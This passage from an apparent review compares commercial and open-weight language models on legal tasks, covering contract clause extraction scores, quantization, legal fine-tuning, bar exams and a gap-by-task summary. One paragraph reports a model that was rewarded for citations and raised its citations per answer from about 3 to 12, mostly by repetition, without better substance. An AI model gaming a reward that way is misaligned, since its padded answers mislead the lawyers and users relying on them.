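F2 is similar but gives recall more weight. Neither measure penalises extra text, so a model could copy ten pages around the right clause and still be counted as correct. A third measure, Jaccard similarity, does penalise extra text. It is the number of words that the answer and the marked passage share, divided by the number of words in either. The last column below shows how often a model answered that there was no clause when there was one.

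| Model | F1 | F2 | Jaccard | Wrongly answered "no clause" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (commercial) | 0.644 | 0.678 | 0.435 | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 (commercial) | 0.641 | 0.672 | 0.472 | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (commercial) | 0.523 | 0.578 | 0.458 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (commercial) | 0.497 | 0.604 | 0.506 | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking (open-weight) | 0.540 | 0.512 | 0.391 | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 8B (open-weight) | 0.530 | 0.453 | 0.340 | 24.8% |
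| Qwen3 14B (open-weight) | 0.473 | 0.418 | 0.400 | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.300 | 21.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B (open-weight) | 0.391 | 0.421 | 0.446 | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B (open-weight) | 0.188 | 0.246 | 0.311 | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that commercial models are more often correct. That is clearly true of the two GPT models, but the small Qwen3 8B beat both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on F1. All four commercial models beat every open-weight one on F2, which penalizes missed passages more than false alarms. The two scores imply that Gemini captured about 70% of the marked passages in full, compared with about 50% for Qwen3 8B with thinking, but raised many more false alarms. A lawyer can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, while a missed clause may surface after the deal closes, so F2 is probably the better guide for contract review.

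The last column can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues call it impressive that Gemma 3 4B never overlooked a clause completely, but its F1 and F2 scores imply that it also offered a clause for more than 80% of the questions where there was none to find.

Without thinking, Qwen3's F1 rose from 0.411 with 4 billion parameters to 0.530 with 8 billion, then fell to 0.473 with 14 billion. Thinking raised F1 slightly for the 8-billion model but lowered it for the other two, and the 4-billion model dropped to 0.075. That model wrongly answered "no clause" only 20% of the time, so it usually found something, but it captured the whole passage in only about 5% of cases. Much of that failure may come from trouble copying the text exactly.

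Compression did more damage when the model was thinking. Without thinking, Qwen3 8B's F1 was 0.530 at 16 bits, 0.491 at 8 bits and 0.475 at 4 bits. With thinking, it fell from 0.540 to 0.307 and 0.187. The 4-bit loss without thinking seems reasonable for a model that needs a quarter of the memory, but with thinking the compressed model seems broken. Answers that stopped early could have added to the drop. A firm should test the exact compressed file it plans to use, in the same mode.

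Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B clause by clause. GPT-4.1 mini reached an F1 of around 0.9 for governing law and the names of the parties, but both models scored close to zero on uncapped liability and joint ownership of intellectual property, which are among the clauses that matter most.

The 15 open-weight entries are eight models in different modes and compressions. The largest has 14 billion parameters, although DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion, was already available. The study therefore shows how far small local models were behind GPT-4.1 in mid-2025, which was useful to a firm with one graphics card, but not how far behind open-weight models were as a group. Its claim that most of the models work at the level of a junior legal assistant has no direct support, because no junior assistants took the test. Developers have since replaced all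 of these models, so the ranking is out of date.

### Contracts and exams in 2026

Small local models have improved. Baratov and colleagues ran ten open-weight models, compressed to 4 bits, on ContractNLI, the contract-reading task that Vaddi also used. The best, Gemma 4 26B, got 81.2% right without any training on the task. A much smaller model of an older design got 86.9% after the researchers trained it on labelled examples, so a firm with labelled contracts may not need a large language model for this job. The study included no commercial models, so it can't measure their lead.

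*XLaw-JP-27B* includes a commercial model, Claude Opus 5.5, for reference. In its contract review task, which counts how many points on a checklist a model finds, Claude found 47.5% and XLaw, which runs on one 48 GB card, found 24.0%. Claude also led on drafting, by 97.8% to 82.9%, but that test has only six items. The developers guess that Claude is over 100 times larger, so the two models are not matched for size. No result on the same checklist is available for a leading open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would show how much of the gap a larger open-weight model could close.

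*BenGER* (2026) tested models on German legal reasoning and found that the size of the commercial lead varied by task. Commercial flagship models scored about 20 raw points higher than open-weight ones on one set of cases. For comparison, people working with AI help scored 15.7 points higher than people working alone. The gap between commercial and open-weight models was smaller on a set of longer cases and smallest on short questions of doctrine, where the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro came close to the flagships.

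In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), commercial models averaged 80.4% on closed questions and open-weight models averaged 71.6%. The best open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and GLM 4.6, performed about as well as the commercial group. These averages depend heavily on which models are included. Adding three small Llama models, for example, would lower the open-weight average without changing GLM's scores. The evidence for the gap is also weak, because the reported p-value of 0.038 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

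The open-weight Kimi K2.6 tied for first with two commercial Qwen models on LexRubric's open-ended Chinese tasks. Most of the evidence on long case files comes from agent tests, where the harness can change the models' ranking. In an early run of Harvey's benchmark, for example, the open-weight GLM-5.2 tied with Claude Opus 4.8.

### Does legal training close the gap?

Legal training can close the gap between open-weight and commercial models on tasks that resemble the training, but a newer base model may help just as much. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two small open-weight models the same legal training, so the effect of the training can be separated from that of the base model.

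The training data for Chinese law consisted of 2.7 million examples built from court documents, each with a question, an answer and a chain of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. A smaller set covered case law. The models were first trained to imitate the examples, with equal weight given to the reasoning and the much shorter answer. Further training rewarded correct answers and, for part of the time, things like proper citation format.

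The table shows scores out of 100 on a test of real Chinese cases, on predicting criminal charges (from LawBench, a Chinese benchmark) and on New York judicial ethics (from LegalBench).

| Model | Chinese cases | Criminal charges | New York judicial ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 22.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with legal training | 64.5 | 28.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.1 | 53.7 | 59.6 |
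| Qwen3-8B with legal training | 77.9 | 66.6 | 68.8 |
| Best general open-weight model (Qwen3-235B) | 71.4 | 60.7 | 79.1 |
| Best commercial model | 74.7 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 63.7 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 83.6 (GPT-5.1) |

On the Chinese cases, Qwen3-8B without legal training did about as well as Llama with legal training, and far better on criminal charges. Qwen is newer and probably also saw much more Chinese text in training, which would add to its advantage. On the English ethics questions, though, Qwen without legal training still came within three points of Llama with it.

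This helps explain why older legal models do badly. The study also tested two older Chinese legal models, WisdomInterrogatory and DISC-LawLLM, which scored 37.3 and 44.8 on the Chinese cases, well below Qwen3-8B with no added legal training. Hu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' outdated base models. That is plausible, but nobody ran those base models on the same cases, so we can't tell how much the legal training added.

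The trained Qwen3-8B beat every commercial model on the Chinese cases, even though it is small enough to run on one graphics card. But it had been trained on millions of similar cases and the commercial models hadn't, so the conditions were not equal. On judicial ethics it stayed 15 points behind GPT-5.1. It came first on a third LegalBench task, with 96.4% to GPT-5.1's 94.6%, but this appears to be a lead of one question, since all the scores are consistent with a 55-question test. Several of the researchers also work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

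Comparing only the general models in the table is fairer, because none of them had this training. Among them, the open-weight Qwen3-235B scored three to five points below the best commercial model. On LawBench's other two tasks, predicting the relevant statute and the length of the sentence, open-weight general models scored highest.

Training can also make a model's legal answers look better without improving their substance. When Hu and colleagues kept rewarding a model for citing real statutes, its citations per answer rose from about 3 to 12, mostly through repetition. Its score for applying the right statutes rose only from 66.7 to 66.9.

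Other matched pairs show smaller gains. On *NitiBench+*, with the search tool, two of five Thai or legal versions of larger models scored higher than the models they came from, and three scored lower. For *XLaw-JP-27B*, looking up the law helped more than training did. On the 2026 Japanese bar exam, the base model scored 88 out of 175 from memory and averaged 108 with retrieval. Training it on 150 of its own correct answers to earlier exams, along with some contract reviews, raised the average to 116, and taking the most common of four answers raised the score to 130. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 171. In contract review, the specialised model did no better than its base.

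### The gap by kind of task

| Task | Gap between the best models of each group | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short clauses and other fixed-answer questions in English | Small: under four points on LegalBench | The questions are public, and scores bunch near the top |
| Chinese cases, charges and statutes | Small or none | Most of the models date from 2025 |
| Thai law from memory | Large: 7.40 against 3.92 out of 10 | One country; search narrows the gap considerably |
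| German legal reasoning | Large on one set of cases, small on short questions | Depends on the set of questions |
| Contract review against a checklist | Unclear | Only small open-weight models took the test |
| Drafting contracts | Unclear | Six items, and the models differ greatly in size |
| Agent work on long files | Unclear | The harness and budget can change the order |
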